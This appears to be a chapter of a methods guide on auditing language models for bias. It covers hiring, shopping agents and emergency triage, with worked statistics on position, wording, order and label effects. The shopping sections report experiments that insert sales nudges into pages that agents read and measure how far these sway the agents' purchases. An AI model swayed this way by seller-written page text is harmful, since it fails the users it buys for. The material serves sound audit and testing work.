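Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured price equivalents more directly. They showed models two closely matched products, added a sales message to one and raised its price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose headphones described as a bestseller with over 10,000 customers, and nearly always chose headphones with a neutral extra sentence. The neutral sentence lost its advantage once the headphones cost 2% more than the alternative, but the bestseller claim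 kept its advantage until they cost 13% more, or about $17 on a $130 pair. An audit at equal prices would have found almost no difference between the two messages, because the model chose the headphones nearly every time with either one.

The method fails for a model that ignores prices. Amazon's Nova Micro picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more, and it still chose the bestseller at more than double the price. The message's effect on Nova Micro looks large when measured in money mostly because the model responds weakly to price.

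### Experiments in a mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES to test shopping agents. The agent received a screenshot with eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one. The products were real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, the researchers created 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, randomly assigned tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", and randomly raised or lowered each product's price, rating and number of reviews. Most of the values stayed realistic because they were based on real listings.

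The researchers analyzed the choices with a conditional logit, the main alternative to the linear regression. It gives each product a score, called its utility:

U = position + tags + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ rating + β₃ ln(reviews) + a constant for the product

The chance of choosing product j is then exp(Uⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all eight products. Unlike a linear regression, this formula guarantees that the chances add up to 100% and that making one product more attractive makes the others less likely to be chosen.

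A logit coefficient is a change in utility, and the resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag had a coefficient of 1.06, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(1.06) = 2.9. That raises a 10% chance to 24%, a gain of 14 points, and a 50% chance to 74%, a gain of 24. An AMCE would average such gains over all the products and pages in the experiment. Logit coefficients shrink if a model chooses more randomly, so comparisons between models should use ratios of coefficients, such as a tag's coefficient divided by the price coefficient.

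All three 2025 models in the main experiment preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. The "Overall Pick" tag raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while "Sponsored" lowered it to 8% with both. If a product's rating was 0.1 higher, the seller could charge 67% more without making GPT-4.1 less likely to choose it, but only 28% more with Gemini.

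The models differed most in their reaction to position. The coefficients imply these chances for eight products that are identical except for where they appear:

| Model | Top row, 1st | Top row, 2nd | Top row, 3rd | Top row, 4th | Bottom row, 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 12% |

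Without any position effect, every figure would be 12.5%. All three models favored the top row, but the best position within it differed by model, so a shop could not give a seller the best position for every agent. The effect persisted when the researchers told the models to ignore position, and also when they replaced the screenshot with a plain list of product data.

During the project, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash. Being in the top row lowered a product's odds of purchase by about 7% with the preview version but raised them by about 80% with the official one. The office lamp and toilet paper that the model bought most often also changed, although the products on offer were the same. When Allouah and colleagues repeated their main experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first run, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave nearly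 the same results, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown, even though the model's name was the same.

Later experiments on position used different tasks, so they cannot confirm these exact patterns, but they also found large differences between models. Buecheler and colleagues report that GPT-4o chose the first of two products 56% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B about 97%. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models chose almost evenly across a list, and people favored particular positions more than the models did. GPT-4o's preference for the first product rose to about 65% when little else separated the two, so position should have a larger effect in a list of very similar products than in a list with one clear winner.

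### Interactions

Two attributes interact if the effect of one depends on the other, as the eco-label's effect depended on price in the earlier example. An AMCE can hide such differences because it is an average. In the freelancer study, an Arab man's name lowered the score by 0.026 points when the profile matched the project perfectly. But inexperience lowered the score by 0.071 points less with such a name, so an applicant who matched the project in everything but experience scored 0.045 points higher with it. Both effects are tiny on a ten-point scale and much smaller than the 2.25-point penalty for inexperience.

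Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating an average effect, because each combination of two levels appears less often than either level alone. Baig and colleagues calculated in advance that with 3,024 choice sets they could reliably detect an average effect of rating as small as about 2.3 points, but an interaction between rating and review count only if it was at least about 5.4 points.

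Both that audit and the physician audit found that a high rating helped more when it came from many reviews. This is reasonable, since an average of thousands of reviews is more trustworthy than an average of 45. But percentages can show this pattern even if the two attributes simply add up in the model's utility. If having many reviews always doubled the odds, a hotel with a 10% chance would rise to 18%, a gain of 8 points, and one with a 40% chance would rise to 57%, a gain of 17. The reviews would appear to help highly rated hotels more only because those hotels had a better chance to begin with. Gillani and Baig therefore also looked for the interaction in a conditional logit, where a constant doubling of the odds would not appear as an interaction, and found it in the same direction.

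Buecheler and colleagues tested for interactions with a small full factorial experiment. They used all eight combinations of three sales messages (a claim of popularity, an expert endorsement and a warning of low stock), replacing each missing message with a neutral sentence. GPT-4o's choices were consistent with the messages' effects adding up, but with only six pairs of products, the experiment could have missed a moderate interaction.

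### Implausible combinations

Drawing each attribute independently sometimes produces a hotel with excellent reviews at the lowest price, or a poorly reviewed one at the highest. Such profiles are rare in practice, and a model may react to them unusually. Baig and colleagues checked this by leaving out sets in which one hotel was at least as good as another in every respect. The effects of rating and price changed by about 2.4 points, a small change compared with effects of 30 points.

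Other combinations are impossible. A freelancer who has never completed a project on Malt cannot have client ratings or a badge, so Hoffmann and colleagues allowed only five kinds of reputation: no projects, one project with or without a badge, and five projects with or without a badge.

Ruling out combinations makes the attributes dependent on each other. If the five kinds are equally common, freelancers with a badge have completed three projects on average and those without one have completed two. Comparing the two groups directly would mix the effect of the badge with the effect of having completed more projects. The auditor has to leave out the newcomers, and can then measure the effect of a badge only for freelancers who have completed at least one project. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided the problem by treating the five kinds of reputation as levels of a single attribute.

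### Average effects and majority preferences

Conjoint experiments became popular in political science for studying which candidates voters prefer. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik argued in 2022 that researchers were misreading the results. For example, a positive average marginal component effect (AMCE) for female candidates does not mean that most voters prefer women, because the AMCE combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it.

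The same can happen in an audit. Suppose an assistant serves three kinds of travelers equally often and always recommends the hotel they prefer. Each request lists two hotels, each priced at random at one of three equally likely levels. Two kinds of traveler want the cheaper hotel and, if the prices are equal, the one without an eco-label. The third kind wants an eco-label whatever the price. When only one hotel has a label, the assistant recommends it to the first two kinds a third of the time, when it is cheaper, and to the third kind every time. The labeled hotel is therefore recommended in (1/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 3 = 56% of these requests. When the pairs in which both hotels or neither have a label are included, the AMCE is +5.6 points, even though two thirds of the travelers prefer the hotel without the label at equal prices.

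Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied that the AMCE measures an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote, which is central to the study of elections. They argued that the measure should reflect how strongly voters care about an attribute, because that determines whether it will outweigh everything else voters know about the candidates. Ganter argued in a 2023 paper that the AMCE suits studies of what causes a profile to be chosen, but that studies of preferences need a different measure.

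Most audits have the first purpose. A hotel owner who wants to know whether a label will bring more recommendations needs the 5.6 points and doesn't need to know whether most travelers like labels. A developer who wants to know whether the assistant serves each traveler well needs separate results for each kind of traveler. In the hotel audit, belonging to a chain lowered a hotel's chance by 1.8 points on average. For the couple who cared about sustainability, it hurt the hotel's chance as much as adding $16.50 to the price, while for the business traveler it had no detectable effect.

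## Choosing scenarios and realistic context

Random assignment makes the comparison between two names or two prices fair within an audit's scenarios, but those scenarios may still be atypical. If an auditor's 20 hiring scenarios are all for office jobs, sending more requests about them won't show how a name affects recommendations for nurses or truck drivers.

### Sampling scenarios

When an auditor draws scenarios at random from a larger population, such as all entry-level jobs posted last year, precision depends on the number of scenarios as well as the number of requests. Suppose the effect of a name varies between jobs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With ten jobs, the estimate will typically miss the average for all jobs by about 4/√10 = 1.3 points, even if the auditor sends a million requests about each job. With 100 jobs, the typical error is 0.4 points.

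An auditor may instead want to learn what makes an effect larger or smaller. Randomly drawn jobs are poorly suited to this because they differ in pay, employer and occupation all at once. The auditor has to change one feature of the scenario and keep the rest the same.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared scenarios in Japanese hiring. Five models scored 60 résumés under men's and women's names. The finance résumés were for jobs as a finance manager or a secretary, and the healthcare résumés were for jobs as a doctor or a nurse. Résumés with women's names scored higher in all four roles. Relative to how much it varied, the effect was about 1.5 times as large for secretaries as for nurses. But the résumés and the employer also differed between those two roles, so the role may not be the reason.

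A finding can also keep its direction in new scenarios but change in size. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested for the same advantage in hiring, lending and medical triage with 40,726 requests to five models. They found it again, at roughly half the published size.

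### Real files and invented ones

To cover many kinds of decisions at once, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model write templates for situations such as hiring or granting credit. They filled in people of different races and genders, sometimes stating these traits and sometimes only implying them with names and pronouns. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, adapted the method with 116 templates of about a paragraph each. Templates take little effort to write and cover decisions for which no public files exist, but a paragraph leaves out most of what a real file contains. The models of 2023 are also now mainly of historical interest.

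Removing private information from real files can also make them less realistic. Keita and colleagues used résumés from a public collection of 2,484, of which 2,483 list every employer as "Company Name". A famous employer's name therefore cannot influence a model's response to these résumés, though it could in actual use.

Auditors who write the profiles know how qualified each applicant is. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built 210 résumés for 14 jobs, each with a known pattern of required and preferred qualifications. Fifteen experts checked the job descriptions and the intended ranking of the candidates. The researchers could therefore test whether a model identified the better applicant as well as whether a name affected its output.

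Many auditors now have models write their test materials. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a chain of model agents that writes neutral résumés and then adds one demographic signal at a time. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models in Singapore, gave its model-written résumés realistic weaknesses but acknowledges that they are less varied than résumés written by people. If the résumés resemble one another, a hundred of them may provide far less evidence than a hundred independent cases.

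Hoffstedde and colleagues combined the approaches by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite real résumés in the standard Japanese format. The rewritten résumés kept the applicants' real careers but replaced their prose with Claude's. Claude was also one of the five models that scored the résumés.

### Close cases

A name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the applicant is near the cutoff. An audit in which every applicant is clearly qualified will therefore show no effect, even if the model is strongly biased toward some names.

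Suppose a model rates applicants' qualifications on a scale where the average is 50 and the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. It adds 2 points for a group A name and accepts everyone who reaches the cutoff. The name changes the decision for applicants who fall short by 2 points or less:

| Cutoff | Accepted, group B | Accepted, group A | Gap in points | B's rate divided by A's |
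|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 93.3% | 95.5% | 2.2 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 0.86 |
| 63 | 9.7% | 13.6% | 3.9 | 0.71 |

The model's treatment of names doesn't change from row to row, but the measured gap ranges from almost nothing to 7.9 percentage points. Using stronger applicants would have the same effect as lowering the cutoff. The gap in percentage points is largest when the model accepts about half the applicants, but the ratio between the groups' acceptance rates keeps falling as the cutoff rises. At a cutoff of 63, the ratio is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

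An audit should report the acceptance rate next to the gap, and use applicants of about the same quality as those the employer would receive. An auditor can also ask the model for a score, which may change even when the decision does not. Roy and colleagues found that scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did.

Auditors can create close cases by asking a model to choose between two equally qualified candidates. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models could decline to choose, but when the résumés contained demographic information, most models picked one anyway in more than 10% of cases. Such pairs can reveal small preferences, but they exaggerate how often a preference would change the choice between ordinary applicants, who are seldom equally qualified.

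### Simple and realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks tested whether models that look fair in simple prompts remain fair in more realistic ones. They took 120 real résumés from information technology, dropped nine very long ones, and gave each of the rest names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman. Each model then decided whether to interview the candidate.

The simple prompts contained little besides the résumé and the task. The realistic prompts also included the name of an employer such as Meta or General Motors, a long description of the company's culture from its careers page, and sometimes job locations. In some prompts, the researchers also told the model that more than 200 people had applied for ten interviews and that it should accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%.

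Every prompt, simple or realistic, included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, warned against both harming and favoring historically disadvantaged groups. The main results are averages over the four instructions.

With simple prompts, the racial gaps were at most about 2 percentage points. Adding details about Meta produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answered only yes or no. In Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The largest average gaps reached 12 points, and some combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black over white candidates and women over men.

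The details interacted in ways that would have been hard to predict. When Karvonen and Marks asked the three commercial models to reason briefly before answering, the gap seen with Meta's details disappeared, but it returned when they added the top-10% rule. (The models' reasoning never mentioned race or gender, as a later section discusses.) They suspected that Meta's language about diversity had caused the gap, but deleting that language left the gap about the same. The gap also appeared when they used a description of Palantir and a job in Texas.

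Part of the increase may come from having many more candidates near the cutoff, since Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with simple prompts and 40% with realistic ones. If qualifications follow a bell curve, as in the table above, a preference that causes a 2-point gap at the higher acceptance rate would cause a gap of slightly less than 4 points at the lower one. The observed gap was 11 points, so the company details probably also made the model give more weight to the name.

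A very selective hiring rule can also hide a gap between groups. Under the top-10% rule, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone, which left too few acceptances to compare, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. When they relaxed the rule to 20 interviews, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 39% of candidates, and interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates than for white and male ones.

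The researchers also tested whether hiding names would be enough. They removed names from the résumés and added membership in the "Alumni Tech Network" of one college. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, signaled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signaled a white one. When the prompt included details about Meta, the open models favored the candidates from Howard and Morehouse.

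A college also conveys prestige and location, although the researchers had roughly matched the colleges on both. To check whether race was involved, they averaged the numbers a model computes internally while reading texts about Black people and, separately, texts about white people, and found the direction in which the two averages differed. They then held the model's internal numbers at the midpoint along that direction while it judged the résumés. The gap between the colleges shrank considerably, even though the texts used to find the direction had nothing to do with colleges. This suggests that the models responded to race, or at least to things they associate with it.

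These prompts were more realistic, but the researchers added the employer's name, the locations and the culture description together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The prompts still lacked a detailed job description, and every résumé came from one field.

### Evidence from later models

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) later repeated parts of this experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They reused the résumés, paired with job descriptions, on seven models that were mostly released in 2025. They had one language model propose features that might affect a decision and then, for each feature, write one version of each résumé with more of it and one with less. The significant race and gender effects they reported were about 3 to 5 percentage points and again favored Black and female candidates.

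The audit by Gao and colleagues included newer models, but its prompts gave only the employer's name, job title, location and date, with no culture description, top-10% rule or instruction against bias. Besides the lean toward Black names described earlier, the researchers found that 10 of the 12 models from 2024 onward that they tested for gender favored women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no detectable gap by race or gender.

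Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender. Without this instruction, women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale, and adding it made no meaningful difference overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the five models, was among those that favored women most.

The gaps have therefore mostly kept the same direction, with GPT-5.4-mini a notable exception. But none of these studies compared simple prompts with realistic ones, so they don't show whether company details still widen the gap in models released in 2026.

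### Nudges in a web shop

Online shopping agents read web pages that sellers have written to influence buyers. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, software that intercepts a page before the agent reads it and inserts a nudge, such as "This product is a best seller!", below the product's name. Agents could scroll, click and switch between two product pages before adding one product to the cart, whereas the mock shop described earlier showed agents a single screenshot.

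The researchers formed 50 pairs of similar products and wrote ten nudges. For each pair and nudge, the agent shopped once with no nudge, once with the nudge on the first product and once with it on the second. That makes 50 × 10 × 3 = 1,500 combinations. The researchers then chose pairs with equal ratings, and finally made the prices equal too. Across 17 models, the study included more than 80,000 runs.

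The table shows by how many percentage points a nudge raised a product's chance of being chosen:

| Model | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |

A single sentence was more likely to decide the choice when the products were otherwise similar, so an audit that used only equal products would greatly overstate how often nudges succeed in a real shop. GPT-4.1 Nano was insensitive for another reason, which is that it preferred the first product by about 90 points, so almost nothing else could affect its choice.

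Cherep and colleagues also had 30 people make 50 choices each among the original pairs. They conclude that agents are more easily influenced than people, but the evidence for this is clearer for ratings than for nudges. A nudge raised people's chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points, a larger effect than in nine of the 17 models. The participants didn't choose between the equalized products, so there is no human result to compare with the effects of around 50 points.

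When the researchers told the agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, expert nudges had almost no effect. Real users often state such preferences, but the main experiment left them out. The pages and clicks made the task more realistic, while the researchers kept control by limiting each choice to two products and excluding products that came in several options.

### Teams of models in an emergency department

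Some systems have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether this discussion removes the effect of a patient's race. They used records from a real emergency department to write descriptions of 120 patients, and changed only the word for the patient's race. The models rated urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies answered independently, discussed the case for two rounds, and passed their answers to a final step that produced the decision. The researchers tried five models and four ways of arranging the discussion: each copy could read all the others, each could read only its two neighbors in a ring, each could read only the one before it in a chain, or the copies communicated through a central one.

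Before any discussion, switching the patient's race between Black and white changed the urgency rating in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of those changes were noise, because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.7. But noise alone would not explain why, when the ratings differed, the Black patient's case was usually rated more urgent (99 times to 11 in Llama and 63 to 26 in Phi-4).

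The gap in the teams' decisions was in the same direction in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement. Wang and colleagues emphasize that every model had at least one arrangement in which the team's gap was at least as large as the gap between the independent answers. But their figures give an average gap across the 20 combinations of 0.044 urgency levels both before and after the discussion, equivalent to moving about one patient in 23 up by one level.

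Removing words about race only before the final step did not help, because the copies' earlier ratings already reflected race. Telling each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Leaving race out from the start eliminated the gap by design, with little change in accuracy. Comparing accuracy between the groups would not have revealed the problem, since the models were about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

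Testing a single copy can also miss effects that arise in discussion. When the copies communicated through a central copy, some began to order more imaging for male patients after the first round, although their independent answers had shown no such pattern. The difference was gone by the final decision. This result is based on only ten cases, so it is a reason to test whole teams but not firm evidence of bias against women.

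Because the patients' data were real and subject to privacy rules, the researchers ran every model on their own computers instead of sending records to an outside company. This excluded the leading commercial models. The cases also came from a single source, and a real hospital might combine different models in one team.

### From a bare model to a product

An audit of a bare model measures how it responds to the auditor's prompts. A hiring product adds its own instructions, software that extracts information from résumés, a cutoff and often a human reviewer. If the product deletes names before the model reads the résumé, any effect of names on the bare model will not reach applicants. If only the top few applicants get interviews, a small effect on scores could decide many close cases. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system.

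The parts of a product can also interfere with each other. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a privacy filter that replaced each candidate's name with a marker. This removed nearly all of the advantage for women, but the edited prompts triggered GPT-4o's own content filter, and 42% of the requests ended in refusals. Separate tests of the model and the privacy filter would not have revealed these refusals.

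Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* advises matching an audit to how the model is used. An auditor with access to the hiring product can submit complete applications, using the employer's real job descriptions and cutoff, and record who advances. An auditor without access can imitate the product's prompt and rerun the audit with different company details and acceptance rates to see how much the result depends on them.

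The distinction also matters in court. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. An audit of a bare language model could not settle such claims, because they concern what the company's software did to applicants.

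## Prompt wording, order and answer labels

An employer can ask a model "Should we interview this applicant?" or "Would you invite this applicant to an interview?" and get different answers about the same résumé. The order in which a prompt lists applicants and the labels the model has to answer with can also change the answer. An auditor can measure these effects, but an auditor who is measuring something else has to keep them from distorting the results.

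### Wording as a treatment or a nuisance

Wording is the treatment when an auditor wants to know how phrasing affects recommendations. *DeFrame* (2026), for example, compares positively and negatively framed versions of the same decisions in eight small open models. The models tended to make more favorable decisions about minority groups under the positive framing. When an auditor is studying the effect of names instead, wording is a nuisance variable, and the auditor averages the results over different phrasings.

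Crossing every wording with every name separates the two effects. Suppose an auditor sends each résumé with both wordings and both kinds of name, and gets these shares of yeses:

| Request | White name | Black name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should we interview this applicant?" | 62% | 58% | 4 points |
| "Would you invite this applicant to an interview?" | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

The average gap between the names is 3 points, and the average difference between the wordings is 60 − 49 = 11 points. Name and wording also interact, since the gap between the names is twice as large with the "Should we" wording. To save money, the auditor can draw one wording at random for each résumé and use it under both names.

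Pairing names unevenly with wordings or résumés creates false effects. Suppose names have no effect, and "Should we" gets 60% yeses while the other wording gets 49%. If 80% of the white names but 20% of the Black names are paired with "Should we", the white names get 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 49 = 57.8% yeses and the Black names get 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 49 = 51.2%. The auditor would report a racial gap of 6.6 points that came entirely from the wording. Similarly, if Black names are paired with weaker résumés under one wording only, that wording will seem to cause discrimination. Vohra and Ravikiran found this mistake in a reworded part of their own audit.

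### Writing paraphrases

Changing "Is this applicant qualified?" to "Should we interview this applicant?" changes what is being asked, because an employer with ten interview slots may turn down many qualified people. To avoid such changes in meaning, Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, restricted the wording of their five versions of a question about whether a model agreed with a stereotype. The versions ranged from "Do you agree with this statement?" to "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?" The researchers banned words such as "true" and "acceptable", which would have turned a question about agreement into one about facts or morals. They also kept the possible answers and the output format the same.

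Auditors who need many paraphrases can have a model write them. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 rules for making one kind of change at a time, such as replacing words with synonyms or making a sentence more formal. They then checked whether each paraphrase followed the rule, kept the meaning and sounded like something a real user would write.

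The researchers compared human judgments of 4,452 of these paraphrases with the results of automatic filters. People had accepted 93% of the formal paraphrases that passed the filters, but only 43% of the passing paraphrases that switched between active and passive voice. An auditor who relies on filters should therefore read a sample of the paraphrases that pass.

The effect of one kind of paraphrase can also differ from the average effect. On a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, paraphrasing lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by only 0.12% overall, but formal wording raised it by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. An employer who writes formally would therefore learn very little from the average.

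### One prompt or many

With 100,000 résumés and one prompt wording, an auditor can measure the gap between two names under that wording to within a fraction of a point. But the gap may differ under other wordings, and, as with sampling jobs, sending more requests cannot make up for testing too few wordings. If an employer's software always sends the same prompt, the auditor needs to test only that prompt.

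Gan and colleagues measured how much a wider range of prompts helps with a fixed number of requests. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 stereotypes. The prompts covered 18 conditions, which varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the source of the stereotype and the tone. Each condition had 20 templates, so each model had 18 × 20 × 200 = 72,000 combinations of template and stereotype. The reference score was the share of answers that endorsed the stereotype, averaged over all these combinations.

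The researchers then simulated small audits by drawing 200 of these answers per model, and repeated this 10,000 times for each way of choosing them:

| Choice of 200 answers | Average error in the score | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 points | 4.8% |
| All 18 conditions, one template each | 1.75 points | 5.5% |

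Covering more conditions steadily reduced the error, to 6.28 points with four and 3.80 with nine. Choosing conditions at random did almost as well as deliberately covering all 18, so an auditor can get most of the benefit without a detailed plan.

These errors probably overstate how much a single template could distort an audit of names. The 18 conditions include different tasks, such as completing a sentence or rating agreement, as well as paraphrases. The errors are also in the level of a score, whereas an audit of names measures the difference in scores between names. If a wording adds 10 points to the yes rate for both names, the gap between them doesn't change.

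Paraphrasing alone still changed some answers. Across the five ways of asking about agreement, each model's score varied by 5 to 14 points, and 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs got different answers. Some of this variation was noise, since identical requests also got different answers at times, even at temperature zero. In a fairer comparison, 10.5% of answers changed across three different wordings and 6.3% changed across three identical requests. The 95% interval for the difference was about 1.0 to 7.5 points, but it included zero when the researchers allowed for the small number of models, so the result may not hold for other models.

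### The order of the options

With two options, an auditor can counterbalance by asking in both orders and averaging the results. If a model picks one hotel 70% of the time when the prompt lists it first and 50% when the prompt lists it second, its preference for that hotel is (70 + 50)/2 = 60%, and the position effect is 70 − 50 = 20 percentage points. An auditor who always listed the white name first would mistake a position effect for a racial one.

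*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) applies this method to "System One" models, which return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. The commercial version, Jev, appeared in September 2026, and companies already use it to score job candidates. In one test, the researchers asked which of two sentences was more stereotypical. In the most extreme result, the stereotypical sentence received a probability of 1.00 when it came first and 0.005 when it came second. These average about 0.50, so position almost entirely decided the answer. In another test, swapping two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model.

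Three candidates can appear in six orders, but ten can appear in about 3.6 million. A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are candidates, and it puts each candidate in each position once. For four candidates, the orders could be ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. B directly follows A in three of these, so the auditor should also randomize which candidate gets which letter.

Vohra and Ravikiran used Graeco-Latin squares to build lists of four applicants in which each racial group appeared equally often in each position and at each level of quality. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). Relative to how much ranks varied, this was about twice the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two could have been due to chance.

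Counterbalancing stops a model's preference for a position from helping any particular option, although the preference remains. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten answers to each dilemma, with each answer reflecting a different regional culture. A Latin square put each answer first in 10% of the lists, so all ten had the same chance to benefit from that position. When the models chose the answer for Confucian Asia, it was listed first 15.6% of the time rather than 10%.

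Averaging results over option orders can also hide changes in individual cases. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), reordering the options barely changed the accuracy of two versions of Jev, but the set of cases they got wrong grew by 27.3% to 28.5% across eight arrangements.

A position effect measured in one setting may not hold in another. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models' choices moved toward the start of the list as lists got longer. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Gemma 4 favored the first option under all ten wordings, but the preference was about five times as strong under one wording as under another. Auditors should therefore vary order and wording together and use lists of realistic length.

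### Answer labels

An answer label is the word or symbol a model has to return, such as "yes" or "1". *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether System One models choose an option for its label or for the definition attached to it. In one task, "no" meant "No human attention is warranted" and "yes" meant "A human should inspect this run". The researchers then swapped the two definitions in the prompt, so that "no" meant a human should inspect the run. A model that follows the definitions should then return the other label.

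They did this for 1,200 questions with several pairs of labels. The table shows how often Jev and Laya, an open model, ended up choosing a different definition:

| Labels | Laya | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 76.9% | 32.5% |
| rejected/accepted | 45.8% | 13.8% |
| 0/1 | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| Random strings | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Swapping the answer labels "yes" and "no" flipped a larger share of Laya's decisions than swapping 0 and 1, by 70.4 percentage points. Repeating identical requests to Jev changed at most 1.33% of its decisions, so noise does not explain the effect of "yes" and "no".

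The researchers also measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen yes case a higher score than a randomly chosen no case. Guessing would give 50%. With "yes" and "no" swapped, Laya's figure fell from 93.8% to 23.2%, so it usually scored the no case higher. Jev's fell from 81.5% to 58.1%.

In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) found an even larger effect in Jev. Swapping "yes" and "no" flipped 50.5 of every 100 answers, compared with 1.3 for identical repeats. Sun and colleagues left out questions whose definitions began with "yes" or "no", which may partly explain their lower figure. Digits and random strings again made little difference, with at most 2.8 flips per 100.

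Ordinary language models had the same weakness. The swap flipped 17.2% of answers from Gemma-4-31B and between 40.3% and 48.7% from Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. But it flipped only 4.2% to 6.5% of answers from four of the larger decision models, all built on language models, so the problem can be largely avoided.

Neutral labels are safer for yes-or-no questions, but they can reduce accuracy on questions with more options. When Sun and colleagues gave Laya questions with three to sixteen options and replaced the original labels with letters, 52.4% of its decisions changed and its accuracy fell from 56.4% to 27.8%. The choice of neutral labels can also affect the answers. In *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), one model changed 2.18% of its answers when numbers replaced the original labels and 14.28% when the letters ran in reverse, with the options in the same order. An auditor should try several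 formats and use each one equally often with every name.

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a further check in which the same request is sent with the case, here the résumé, left blank. If a model gives the same answers with and without the résumés, it is probably answering from the labels and instructions alone. A name on the résumé could not affect such answers, so an audit would find no bias, even if the model is biased when given other labels.

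### Details that should not matter

An inferior candidate can change the choice between two better ones. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hire for six jobs. For a nursing job with two equally important skills, the candidates were:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
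| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C, the decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

C is worse than A at both skills, but better than B at patient care. Adding C should never make A more likely to get the job, since a new candidate can only reduce A's share of the choices or leave it unchanged. But when such a decoy was added, GPT-3.5 became more likely to choose the candidate who was better than the decoy at both skills for all six jobs, and GPT-4 did so for five of the six. The researchers tested every order of the candidates and averaged the results, so position does not explain this. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect.

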